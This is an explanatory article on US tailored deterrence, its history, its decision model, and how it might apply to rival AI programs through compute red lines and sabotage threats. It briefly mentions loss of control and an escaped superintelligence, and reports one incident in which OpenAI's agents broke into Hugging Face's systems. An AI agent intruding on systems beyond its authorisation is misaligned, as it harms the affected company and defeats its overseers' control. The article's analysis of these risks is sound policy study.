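# Tailored deterrence and its use against rival AI programs

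## What tailored deterrence is and how it became US policy

Tailored deterrence is a US defense doctrine in which planners fit their threats, promises and messages to a particular adversary, based on what its leaders value, how they see the situation and how they make decisions. The Pentagon formally adopted the idea in its 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review, a report on strategy and forces that it sent to Congress every four years at the time. Administrations of both parties kept it. Most writing on the doctrine concerns nuclear weapons and a few states (Russia, China, North Korea and Iran). The reasoning extends, at least in principle, to any act a leader might consider and decide against, including racing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence.

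### The basic terms

To deter an opponent is to discourage it from acting by shaping what it expects to happen if it does. The opponent is still physically free to act, but it holds back because it dislikes the consequences it foresees. Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, recalls that a Harvard study group in 1983 called this the "crystal ball" effect. The image is useful because deterrence depends on what the opponent thinks will happen.

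Deterrence by punishment threatens an adversary with harm that would outweigh its gain from acting. US doctrine calls this cost imposition. The textbook case is a threat to destroy Moscow in reply to a nuclear strike on New York. Deterrence by denial makes the adversary expect the act to fail. The *2026 National Defense Strategy*, which the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) issued in January 2026, relies on denial in the western Pacific. It calls for a strong defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, so that Beijing will see no prospect of a successful attack there.

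Assurance is a credible promise that an adversary which holds back will get an outcome it can accept. An opponent that expects to suffer whether or not it complies has no reason to comply. The same 2026 strategy offers Beijing a promise of this kind: the department wrote that it does not aim to dominate China, or to "strangle or humiliate" it. (American officials more often use "assurance" for promises to allies, which is a different thing.)

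Credibility is the opponent's belief that the deterrer can carry out a threat or promise and would choose to. In August 2026, Pentagon policy chief Elbridge Colby said that some nuclear options have consequences "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", and that a president who had only those options might refuse to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). A threat to use them lacks credibility if the opponent suspects the president would refuse.

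### Assured destruction

The doctrine that tailored deterrence replaced did not take the particular opponent into account. In a classified 1964 memorandum for President Johnson, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wrote that US forces must be able to destroy 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people by his estimate, and more than two thirds of Soviet industry. He settled on a slightly lower standard of 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. McNamara called this capability assured destruction, and it remained the main declared US approach from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s.

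The percentages rested on an assumption that all rational opponents calculate alike. If any sane leader would find the loss of a quarter of his people unbearable, planners don't need to know who the leader is. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended this view for decades. Faris quotes him as saying that leaders' mental abilities hardly matter when "nobody but an idiot" could fail to grasp what nuclear weapons do. Waltz expected the threat to work equally well on Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong Il. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped the field, thought a strategist could predict a good deal by asking how he himself would behave if he were thinking clearly. But Schelling left open whether a theory of rational behavior gives good insight into actual behavior. Critics call Schelling's method mirror imaging.

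Henry Rowen, who served in McNamara's Pentagon, later explained that the percentages were mainly meant to settle how much force was enough, so that McNamara could turn down requests from the armed services and Congress for more money. This helps explain the later quarrel over tailoring, because someone can reject the psychology behind assured destruction and still want a limit on the arsenal.

### Tailoring before it had the name

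Doubts that all opponents are rational in the same way go back almost to the start of the nuclear age. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, is the best-known advocate of tailored deterrence. In *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring* (2026), he traces its roots to a 1951 study by Nathan Leites at the RAND Corporation on how the Soviet leadership made decisions. In 1964 a committee of American psychiatrists concluded that deterrence built on universal patterns of behavior rested on "dubious psychological assumptions".

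US policy began to change ten years later, in 1974, when Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger issued guidance on the use of nuclear weapons. Payne counts it as an early official instruction to adapt deterrence to the goals and perceptions of the Soviet leadership in particular. The Carter administration went further in 1980. Its officials concluded that Soviet leaders most valued their own political control and their military forces, and that the United States therefore had to hold those at risk, meaning be able to destroy them. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the reasoning to senators in a top-secret hearing that September, and the Senate printed a censored transcript the following year.

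The opponent was still the Soviet Union, as it had been for McNamara. The target changed because officials had asked what Soviet leaders in particular could least bear to lose. No one can know whether the officials were right, because the Soviet Union never tested the threat.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the list of possible opponents grew longer and more varied. On July 7, 1993, Payne gave a briefing called "Deterring Emerging Nuclear Actors?" at a conference sponsored by US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Faris credits him with introducing tailoring as an approach to deterrence after the Cold War. Payne's own institute published her paper, so it may not be impartial about his role, but the 1974 and 1980 decisions are on the public record.

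The name became official in the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of 2006. The Pentagon wrote there that it was continuing its shift away from a "one size fits all" notion of deterrence, toward approaches suited to three classes of adversary:

- advanced military competitors
- regional states with weapons of mass destruction
- terrorist networks

The third class shows most clearly why McNamara's percentages were no longer adequate. A terrorist network has no industry to destroy, and its members may welcome death. Yet the Review contains very little about how any of these adversaries thinks. Most of its passage on tailored deterrence concerns equipment: conventional warheads for submarine-launched missiles, missile defenses, computer network operations and better command systems. A companion document from the same year, the *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept*,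 covers how adversaries think. It gave planners a five-step procedure and a three-part model of the adversary's decision: the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of restraint.

### What later administrations kept and changed

The Obama administration kept tailored deterrence in its 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, which called for approaches based on close knowledge of each adversary's capabilities, values, intent and decision-making.

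The first Trump administration made the idea more concrete by replacing the three classes with four named states. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review (a periodic statement of what US nuclear forces are for) had separate sections on strategies for Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The review defined tailored strategies as those that communicate the costs of aggression to potential adversaries, taking into account how each one calculates costs and risks. This definition covers punishment but leaves out any promise to an adversary that refrains from aggression. The review also proposed adding two lower-yield weapons to the arsenal for use below the level of an all-out exchange.

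In 2022 the Biden administration made tailoring part of what it called integrated deterrence, the combined use of every instrument of national power together with allies. Although Faris holds that the meaning of tailoring did not change, the wording did. The stated aim in 2022 was to lower competitors' view of the net benefits of aggression "relative to restraint". This takes into account how an adversary expects to fare if it does nothing, which the 2018 definition omitted.

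The Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to examine nuclear policy, reported in 2023. According to Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, the commission made tailored deterrence one of six basic tenets, alongside others such as an assured second strike and flexible response. The commissioners wrote that, at its most fundamental, tailored deterrence "holds at risk what each adversary values most". That definition reduces the doctrine to punishment, and Harold Brown could have endorsed it in 1980.

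The second Trump administration's position is less clear. It has not issued its own Nuclear Posture Review. According to *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026), Colby told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 3, 2026 that he planned none and that the 2018 review was sufficient. The January defense strategy gives nuclear forces only a handful of sentences. Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, criticizes this brevity in *Parsing the New National Defense Strategy* (2026). The sentences he quotes promise a robust and modern deterrent and "escalation management", but none contains the word "tailored".

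This is thin evidence that the administration has dropped the concept. In August, Colby praised the 2018 review again and said he had no change in declaratory policy to announce (Colby, 2026, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*). The most natural reading is that the 2018 text, with its four country strategies, is still public policy. Colby also confirmed that his office is reviewing the guidance for using nuclear weapons, which he does not intend to make public, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Outsiders may therefore not learn for years whether the planners' instructions use the term. The wider range of limited options for the president that Colby has described in public would be consistent with tailored deterrence.

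### The dispute over whether to tailor

Payne and Faris argue that tailoring is necessary because rational people differ in what they value and in how much risk they will run. Their best illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Cuba and the Soviet Union shared an ideology and faced the same American threats. On October 27 Fidel Castro cabled Moscow to urge a nuclear strike on the United States, and Che Guevara said afterwards that the Cubans would have fired the missiles at New York if they had kept them. The Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, told Guevara that he could see the Cubans' readiness to die beautifully but did not think it worth doing. A planner who expected both governments to respond to American threats in the same way would have badly misjudged one of them.

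Faris adds an example of mirror imaging from August 1941. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, assured President Roosevelt that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Some of Japan's leaders did expect disaster but chose war anyway four months later.

These cases show that some leaders think in ways that would defeat a standard threat, but they are weaker evidence against Waltz's claim, which concerned nuclear weapons. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor before anyone had such weapons. Castro did not control the missiles in Cuba, and the Soviet government, which did, backed down. The Japanese war minister, Korechika Anami, wanted to fight on after two atomic bombs, but his government surrendered. The Arab leaders of 1973, whom Payne also lists, are a closer counterexample, since Egypt and Syria went to war with a country widely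 believed to have nuclear weapons already. But they were fighting to recover lost territory, and an attacker with such a limited aim can doubt that nuclear retaliation would follow.

Several well-known scholars think the nuclear requirement is simpler, or smaller, than advocates of tailoring suppose. Faris reads a 2023 Atlantic Council paper by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press as favoring a partial return to assured destruction. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 that the existing US arsenal can deter both China and Russia. Stephen Walt wrote in *Foreign Policy* in June 2026 that the quest for nuclear superiority makes no sense. Fetter had made the underlying argument in 1999, when he wrote that no sane adversary would judge any gain worth a significant risk of losing his own society. If he is right, nuclear retaliation is destructive enough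 to deter any sane leader, despite the real differences between them.

Payne and Faris describe these writers as opponents of tailoring, but the label fits only loosely, because choosing a threat is a separate question from deciding how many warheads to build. A planner could study Xi Jinping carefully and conclude that a modest force would deter him. Payne partly concedes this when he writes that some people accept the logic of tailoring but reject it as policy because of how it would affect the size of the arsenal.

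Payne argues that if opponents value different things, and keep some of them in hardened and defended bunkers, the United States needs weapons that can reach all of them. Tailoring, he writes, "mandates a larger and more diverse standing arsenal" than advocates of minimum deterrence would like. The lower-yield weapons of 2018 were justified in a similar way. But the link between tailoring and a larger arsenal is weaker than Payne suggests. In the passage of the 2006 Review that made tailoring official, the Pentagon reported that it had retired the Peacekeeper missile and taken four submarines out of the nuclear force, and announced a cut in deployed Minuteman III missiles from 500 to 450. At that time tailoring meant more conventional and computer-based options and fewer deployed nuclear missiles.

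Payne observes that strategic deterrence has not failed catastrophically since the United States adopted tailoring. This is weak evidence that tailoring works, because deterrence did not fail in the decade of assured destruction either and, as he admits, the absence of an attack reveals little about why none came. He argues more modestly, and more persuasively, that by studying an opponent a government can learn that no threat is likely to deter it while there is still time to choose a different strategy. Such study will always fall short, and Payne, like Christopher Ford in a companion essay, calls applying it an art.

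### Why the question now arises for AI

No one has a figure like McNamara's for a rival AI program, meaning a state's effort, through its own agencies or its companies, to build the most capable AI systems. How much a leader would give up for such a program depends heavily on what that leader expects from AI. Some people expect these programs to produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first state to build it might gain AI supremacy, a lead large enough to give it lasting power over its rivals. A leader who believes this could accept heavy losses to get there first or to stop another state from doing so, while one who regards AI as a useful industrial technology would give up far less. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, would have states deter bids for supremacy by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.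 Tailoring that threat would mean working out how each kind of leader would respond to it.

The Pentagon's stated aim in the 2026 strategy is to prevent anyone, including China, from being able to dominate the United States or its allies. An official in Beijing could state much the same aim toward American AI laboratories. Both countries also face the danger of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intent and they cannot stop it. A leader who takes that danger seriously has a reason to hold back even without foreign threats, while a leader who dismisses it will see restraint mainly as helping the other side.

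## How the doctrine models an adversary's decision

American military planners' standard model of how a leader chooses between acting and holding back comes from U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (version 2.0, December 2006), a guide for commanders. The command assumes that leaders compare their options, estimate the consequences of each, and choose the one that best serves their interests as they themselves define them. The model doesn't cover accidents, automatic responses, or truly irrational leaders, who choose without regard to consequences. The command considers such leaders extremely rare.

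### The decision calculus

The command uses the term "decision calculus" for how an adversary weighs the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of restraint. The consequences of restraint include the gains and losses he expects if he does not act.

Each benefit or cost has a value, which is how much the adversary thinks he would gain or lose, and a probability, which is how likely he thinks the gain or loss is. Either can change without the other. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel grouped his ships together to guard them against sabotage. In the command's view, this would have raised Japan's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed.

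Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, put the model in terms of expected value, which is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. A threat works, he wrote, if it brings the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. In symbols, let B be the gain the adversary hopes for and p the chance he gives it. Let C be the harm he fears and q its chance, and let R be the expected value of restraint. Deterrence holds when

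**pB − qC < R**

with every quantity as the adversary sees it.

Strategic Command lists three "ways" to deter, and each changes a different part of this inequality. Denying benefits lowers p or B, imposing costs (punishment) raises q or C, and encouraging restraint (assurance) raises R. The command's example of encouraging restraint is India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan benefits from its own restraint because India will not use nuclear weapons if Pakistan doesn't, and India gives up little by making the pledge because its defense plans do not depend on striking first. The command wants planners to combine all three ways so that deterrence does not depend on any single one.

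### When restraint looks worse than war

Under an older, simpler rule, a threat works when the adversary would lose more than he gained by acting. This is the special case in which R, the value he expects from restraint, is zero because he expects restraint to leave him where he is. If he expects to lose by waiting, R is negative, and he may act even though he knows he will lose more than he gains by acting.

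Strategic Command's example is Japan in 1941. Japan was losing access to the raw materials its industry needed, and its leaders expected to lose their international standing as a result. They thought this would be worse than a long war with the United States, although many senior officers knew that Japan would probably lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Japanese leaders put the expected gains of war at 30 and the expected costs at 50, for a net value of −20, and put the value of restraint at −40. The inequality predicts war because −20 is better than −40, whereas the older rule predicts peace. To deter Japan, Washington would have had to raise the expected costs or lower the expected gains by more than 20, or make restraint look better than −20.

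The case also shows how pressure can backfire. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer to restrain it. The embargo made further expansion harder, but it also made waiting worse for Japan. When Acheson assured Roosevelt that war would be irrational for Japan, he considered only the consequences of going to war and overlooked those of waiting.

Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 followed a similar pattern, and the evidence is unusually direct because American forces captured Iraqi records after invading Iraq in 2003. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a study based heavily on those records, Iraq owed its neighbors at least $80 billion and by 1989 was spending 22 percent of its budget to service that debt. Oil prices were low, and Iraqi leaders had convinced themselves that Washington was using Kuwait to bring down their regime. They expected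 the United States to respond to an invasion, probably with force. Saddam compared Iraq to an army under artillery fire, halted in front of a minefield, that has to cross quickly or die where it stands.

Some of this was said to please Saddam, but the same study finds that most of his inner circle shared the fear. The invasion suggests that a well-tailored threat would have had to outweigh Saddam's fear of losing power. It does not show that such a threat would have failed, because the United States had issued no specific threat over Kuwait.

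### Attitude to risk

Strategic Command also considers the adversary's willingness to take risks, because few leaders would treat a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000 the same as a certain loss of 20, even though the expected values are equal. A small chance of a terrible loss strongly deters a cautious leader, while a risk-acceptant one gives that loss less weight in pursuit of a large gain.

One way to put this into the inequality is to multiply the expected cost by a weight. For example, a leader is sure of gaining 15 by acting, sees a 2 percent chance of losing 1,000, and expects restraint to leave him at zero. With a weight of 1, acting is worth −5, so he holds back. Facing the same prize and threat, a cautious leader who gives costs a weight of 3 values acting at −45, so a much weaker threat could still deter him. A leader who gives costs a weight of one half values acting at +5 and goes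 ahead.

The command notes that its model borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. One of its main findings is that people will take more risk to avoid a loss than to win an equal gain. If so, a leader's willingness to take risks depends partly on his circumstances. Someone who expects to lose by waiting, as Japanese leaders did in 1941 and Saddam did in 1990, has a low R and may also give less weight to the costs of acting.

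An adversary's attitude to risk also determines whether a threat should be vague or precise. American officials came out of the Cold War believing that it helped to keep opponents guessing about the US response. Strategic Command argues that this holds only for cautious opponents, who find uncertainty threatening because it makes careful calculation impossible. A risk-acceptant leader may see an opening in the same uncertainty and tell himself that the Americans will not respond, or not for long. One of Japanese leaders' main uncertainties in 1941 was how the United States would react to an attack. The command therefore tells planners to increase or reduce an adversary's uncertainty based on how they judge his attitude to risk. If they misjudge him, a vague threat may encourage the act they want to prevent.

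The command believes denial matters more against risk-acceptant leaders because they tend to play down how severe or how likely American retaliation would be. A defense that makes the attack look futile reduces the gain they expect, which they do not play down.

### The command's main example: Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991

Strategic Command applies the model in most detail to the American effort to deter Saddam from using chemical weapons against the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. He had large stockpiles and had used them often in his eight-year war with Iran (Buch and Sagan, 2013, *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*). The command supposes he thought that using them again might slow the coalition's advance, raise its casualties and frighten some of its members into leaving.

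The United States tried to influence all three parts of Saddam Hussein's calculation. It deployed defenses against Iraq's Scud missiles, which lowered the chance that a chemical attack would succeed. To make Saddam expect a harsher punishment, President George H. W. Bush sent him a letter warning that if Iraq used chemical weapons, the American people would "demand the strongest possible response." Many observers took this as a hint of nuclear retaliation. To make restraint more acceptable, Washington made clear that it was fighting only to liberate Kuwait, so Saddam could expect to survive the war if he kept his chemical weapons in storage.

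The missile defenses covered only part of the danger, since Iraq could also deliver chemical agents with artillery, rocket launchers and aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq used no chemical weapons against the coalition. Strategic Command writes that the declaration of limited aims "enhanced deterrence", but warns in the same document that the United States may be unable to tell which of its actions deterred an adversary, or whether any did.

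### What restrained Saddam Hussein

At the time, no one on the American side knew why Saddam had not used chemical weapons. "I don't know the answer but thank God they didn't," the coalition commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters in the last days of the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Poison Gas--a Mystery for the Allies* (1991). Captured Iraqi officers told interrogators that they had received no chemical munitions, and most of them believed that Saddam feared Bush's reaction. FAS judged that fear of retaliation was the most likely explanation.

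Iraqi records have since complicated this account. At a 2010 event summarized in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), David Palkki, then deputy director of the US archive that held many of the records, concluded that the three usual explanations did not fully account for Saddam's decision, even together. These were the nuclear threat, fear that Washington would widen its aims to include overthrowing the regime, and technical problems. The technical explanation was the weakest, since the head of Iraq's weapons programs told Saddam in January 1991 that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready for use.

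Iraqi leaders did fear a nuclear attack. They studied the effects of a 20-kiloton bomb on Baghdad, rehearsed an evacuation and spread out their best troops. They also connected the danger to chemical weapons before the American warning. *Iraq versus the United States* quotes Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz telling a meeting in November 1990 that using chemical weapons "would give them an excuse for a nuclear attack," about two months before Secretary of State James Baker gave him the warning in person. Iraqi leaders were afraid even though Bush had rejected nuclear retaliation for a chemical attack, according to his national security adviser, and a newspaper had reported in October that the military had no such plans.

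Palkki adds that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used no chemical ones. If an adversary expects the same harm whether he acts or not, the harm lowers both sides of the inequality equally and gives him no reason to hold back. A threat deters only to the extent that he thinks acting makes the harm more likely or more severe. Aziz's remark suggests that Iraqi leaders saw some difference, but they saw a smaller one than the command's example implies.

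Bush's letter provides another test because, as quoted by MTV Lebanon (2013), it forbade both the use of chemical weapons and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and threatened "a terrible price" for either. Saddam's forces burned the oil fields anyway, because he expected the smoke to hinder coalition aircraft. The letter alone therefore cannot explain why he obeyed one prohibition and ignored the other. The comparison is imperfect because Baker's spoken warning about chemical and biological weapons was stronger than the letter.

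The promise of limited aims probably did less to restrain Saddam than the command claims. He believed that Washington had been trying to overthrow him since the late 1970s. On February 24, 1991, as the coalition's ground attack began, a colleague told him that its purpose was to occupy Iraq and remove the regime. In another meeting that day, Saddam said that the Americans wanted to destroy Iraq "in its entirety." By then he no longer believed the assurance, if he ever had, but he still did not use the weapons. The war ended a few days later without a march on Baghdad, so it is unknown how he would have responded to one.

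Saddam also held back his chemical weapons because he valued them as a deterrent of his own, a reason the command's example omits. *Iraq versus the United States* cites Buch and Sagan, who describe the weapons as a final trump card that he kept to discourage a nuclear strike or an advance on the capital. He told his advisers that he would use "the other warheads" in return for the warheads the enemy used. After the war, Iraqi officials told United Nations inspectors that the weapons had been meant only as a reply to a nuclear attack on Baghdad. Wartime press reports collected in *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) claimed that front-line commanders had permission to fire chemical munitions once the ground war began, but later scholars think Saddam probably kept that decision for himself.

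Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, reached a similar view of Iraq's restraint toward Israel. Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, none with a chemical or biological warhead. Golov argues that American and Israeli deterrence had some effect, but that Iraq held back mainly because the conditions under which Saddam planned to use unconventional weapons never arose. Golov warns that the records are incomplete, because Saddam had ordered his staff not to document secret weapons projects and had appointed a committee to erase existing records.

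On this evidence, fear of nuclear attack helped to restrain Saddam, but the tailored American messages probably added little to a fear he already had. The model can accommodate these findings, because a weapon kept in reserve is a benefit of restraint and so raises R. But American planners using the model in 1991 could have predicted the right outcome for partly the wrong reasons, and then relied on the same measures against another adversary.

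### The planning steps

Strategic Command turns the model into five steps for planners:

1. State which adversary they want to deter, from what act, and in what circumstances.
2. Assess how the people who will decide see the benefits, costs and consequences of restraint, and why. Planners should also list what they do not know, and work out how rival theories about the adversary would change the result.
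3. Choose which perceptions to change. Against a leader who might escalate a limited war, for instance, planners might want him to think that escalation would make the United States try to overthrow him and that restraint would not.
4. Design actions to produce those changes, and check how they would affect other adversaries as well as this one.
5. Carry out the plan, watch how the adversary responds, and use what they learn to revise the assessment in step 2.

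The command says that planners should look for the most promising ways to move the adversary's calculation toward restraint, rather than try to predict what he will do. It does not expect them to work out the inequality with real numbers, and it considers identifying the point at which deterrence will fail "virtually impossible".

Appendix A of the document illustrates the method with a fictional crisis in which terrorists are preparing biological, radiological and computer attacks on the United States, as the first step in a hostile state's invasion of an American ally. The appendix lists 13 possible military actions and labels each by how it deters. The actions include moving missile defenses to the ally, temporarily blinding a satellite with a laser, striking weapons shipments, sabotaging the terrorists' financial data and demonstrating long-range precision weapons.

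Eleven of the 13 actions are labeled "denying benefits", three "imposing costs" and three "encouraging adversary restraint" (some have two labels). None of the three actions meant to encourage restraint offers the hostile state's leaders an outcome they could accept. One is meant to persuade soldiers to disobey orders to use weapons of mass destruction. Another involves telling the leaders that Washington knows about their support for the terrorists and threatening wider war aims if fighting starts, which is a threat of punishment. The third is meant to cut off a different country's support for the terrorists. The appendix also doesn't describe what the hostile leaders want or fear, although step 2 requires it. The command recognized in its theory that restraint has to be bearable, but its example consists almost entirely of obstacles and threats.

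The procedure also had limited reach within the military. Blackwell (2011), in *Deterrence at the Operational Level of War*, called the framework useful inside Strategic Command but insufficient to guide the regional commands, which would run a campaign. He complained that the regional commands had confined deterrence to one phase of their war plans, and he described that phase as "more hope than plan."

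### Domestic motives and unequal stakes

Schaub thought Strategic Command's framework was a marked improvement because it corrected a basic fault. Earlier theorists and planners had rarely considered what would happen to an adversary that complied, whereas the framework treated restraint as an option with its own expected value.

Schaub's main criticism was that the model focuses on what an adversary wants from other countries. Some leaders provoke foreigners to unite their own people or silence critics. A public threat gives such a leader the foreign enemy he wanted, so it raises B as well as C in the inequality. Schaub suggested quieter measures in these cases, such as defenses that make an attack fail without a show of hostility, or threats and inducements aimed at the domestic groups whose support the leader needs.

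Saddam fits this description in part, since defying the United States promised him prestige at home and in the Arab world even if he lost the battle. Strategic Command could reply that its model already includes such motives, because it lists political and personal factors among an adversary's costs and benefits. But planners still have to think to look for them. Schaub found that the military had no established process for judging how much an adversary wanted to act. Its intelligence manual told analysts to accept the risk of predicting intentions but gave them little guidance on how to do it.

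Too little deterrence and needless deterrence can both be damaging. Schaub's example of the first is a 1950 speech in which Acheson, by then secretary of state, left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter. His example of the second is Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming.

The command warns that an adversary may care far more about the outcome than the United States does, for example because he thinks his regime's survival depends on it. He is then harder to deter, because he is willing to accept greater losses and doubts that Washington would accept the losses that carrying out its threat would bring. Military superiority increases the harm the United States could do, but it does not by itself convince him that the harm is likely. A leader who believed that AI supremacy would decide his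 country's future could be hard to deter for both reasons.

Strategic Command's remedy is to make the threat easier to carry out. Missile defenses and preparations for dealing with an attack would limit the damage an adversary could do in return, and weapons that cause less harm to bystanders would make a president less reluctant to use them. The command also recommends relying more on denial. It acknowledges that when American aims are incompatible with any outcome the adversary could accept, deterrence may play a much smaller role in US strategy, or none at all.

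## Defining what a rival AI program is to be deterred from doing

Planners first write the objective in a fixed form: "Deter adversary X from taking action Y under conditions Z." U.S. Strategic Command requires all three terms because a leader's calculation depends on the action and when it would be taken. A government deciding whether to use chemical weapons at the start of a war weighs different things than it would when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons late in a war it is losing. The command expects national leaders to specify the terms. For rival AI programs, the best-known attempts to specify them come from researchers outside government, who disagree most about Y, the action to be deterred.

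### The act

Strategic Command's model covers only deliberate decisions, so the act to be deterred has to be something a person chooses to do. Nobody chooses to lose control of an AI, so a threat can at most deter the decision to run that risk. Four acts are plausible candidates.

| Act | When it comes | Whether outsiders can see it | Ordinary work a ban would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a compute limit | Before the dangerous system exists | Partly: the buildings, but not what runs inside | A lot |
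| Automating AI research | Possibly just before superintelligence | Poorly | Little if the ban covers only full automation, a lot otherwise |
| Building a superintelligence | Last step of development | Perhaps not until it is finished | Almost none, unless the ban covers the steps toward it |
| Using a lead for military coercion | After the lead exists | Yes | None |

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Large training runs need data centers that are hard to hide. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Khoja write that these buildings are so big and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). But companies also use such data centers to train and run commercial products, so a low limit on compute would stop a good deal of harmless work.

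Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, so one that stayed under the compute limit could gain the forbidden ability later.

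Automating AI research worries people because AI systems could design better AI systems, which could then design still better ones. Hendrycks and Khoja use "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to the AI-assisted research that companies do today. It is their main example of a red line, the stated act that will trigger a threatened response. Banning it would still allow nearly all current commercial work.

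*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in the field, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split over whether red lines were a good idea. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger, one forecaster said. A test score, for example, is easy to check, but a laboratory could pass the test without becoming dangerous, or the reverse. Another participant feared that a line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, out of public view. The 25 were those who accepted from 182 invited, so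 their views may not be typical.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty aimed at the third act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build one, with limited military strikes as a last resort. The measures are meant to apply during development, which is sensible because a finished superintelligence might already protect its owner or have escaped the owner's control. But a state can't act during development unless it can tell which projects are heading toward superintelligence, so it still needs compute and automated research as warning signs.

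Military coercion is the most familiar of the four acts. Governments already try to deter attacks and ultimatums, and the victim of an ultimatum knows it has received one. The drawback is that a rival may be too powerful to deter by the time it attempts coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the claim that sole possession of very powerful AI could give a state a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every field indefinitely. Such a state could ignore threats of retaliation.

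The choice among the four acts therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI would turn into power over other states. If the gains come slowly, a government can wait and forbid only coercion, which leaves commerce unaffected. If they come suddenly, it has to forbid one of the first two acts and accept either a broad ban on ordinary work or a threshold that is hard to observe.

### Preventing a new step or stopping an old one

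Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished deterrence from compellence, the use of threats to make an adversary stop or undo something it has already begun. Strategists usually think compellence is harder. A deterred leader can claim he never meant to act, but a compelled one has to back down publicly. He also has to give up something he already has and, as prospect theory predicts, may take more risks to keep it. He may also suspect that giving in will invite further demands.

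Rehman and two colleagues at RAND found a further difficulty with deterring AI programs, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote and respond to. If the threat is to sabotage a program and the demand is to halt it, the leader loses the program either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he values a completed superintelligence program at 50 and thinks it has a 40 percent chance of surviving sabotage. If it doesn't survive, he gets nothing. Continuing is therefore worth 20 to him and halting is worth 0, so he continues.

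Now suppose that his rival forbids only the last step, full automation of the research, and lets him keep an existing program worth 30. Defying the demand is still worth 20 to him, but complying is worth 30, so the same threat is enough to deter him. The narrow demand works better here because it makes complying worth more.

This is a strong reason to define Y as something the rival has not yet begun. Demanding that laboratories stop using AI in their research would be compellence, since American companies already use it every day. Demanding that they never remove people from the process would still be deterrence in the autumn of 2026, since the companies say people are still involved. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat against especially risky methods can be useful even when a rival refuses to give up the race, because it may push the rival toward safer methods.

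### Who the adversary is, and in what circumstances

Strategic Command wants planners to consider both the leaders who would give an order and the people who would carry it out, rather than treat a state as a single decision-maker. For an AI program, the target of deterrence could be a head of state, a ministry, a company's executives or even its engineers.

In the United States, private companies do most frontier AI development, and several openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Their executives can stop this work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

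A Chinese official who wanted to deter the American program would have to decide whether to deter the president or the company executives, because the two don't always want the same thing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

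Private firms also change what a government must do to comply with a threat. A government can usually comply by doing nothing, but here it has to restrain the companies. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, suggests that governments may let their firms forge ahead for fear that any interference would spoil their chance of winning. The same red line can therefore be deterrence for a company that has not crossed it and something closer to compellence for the government that has to hold the company back.

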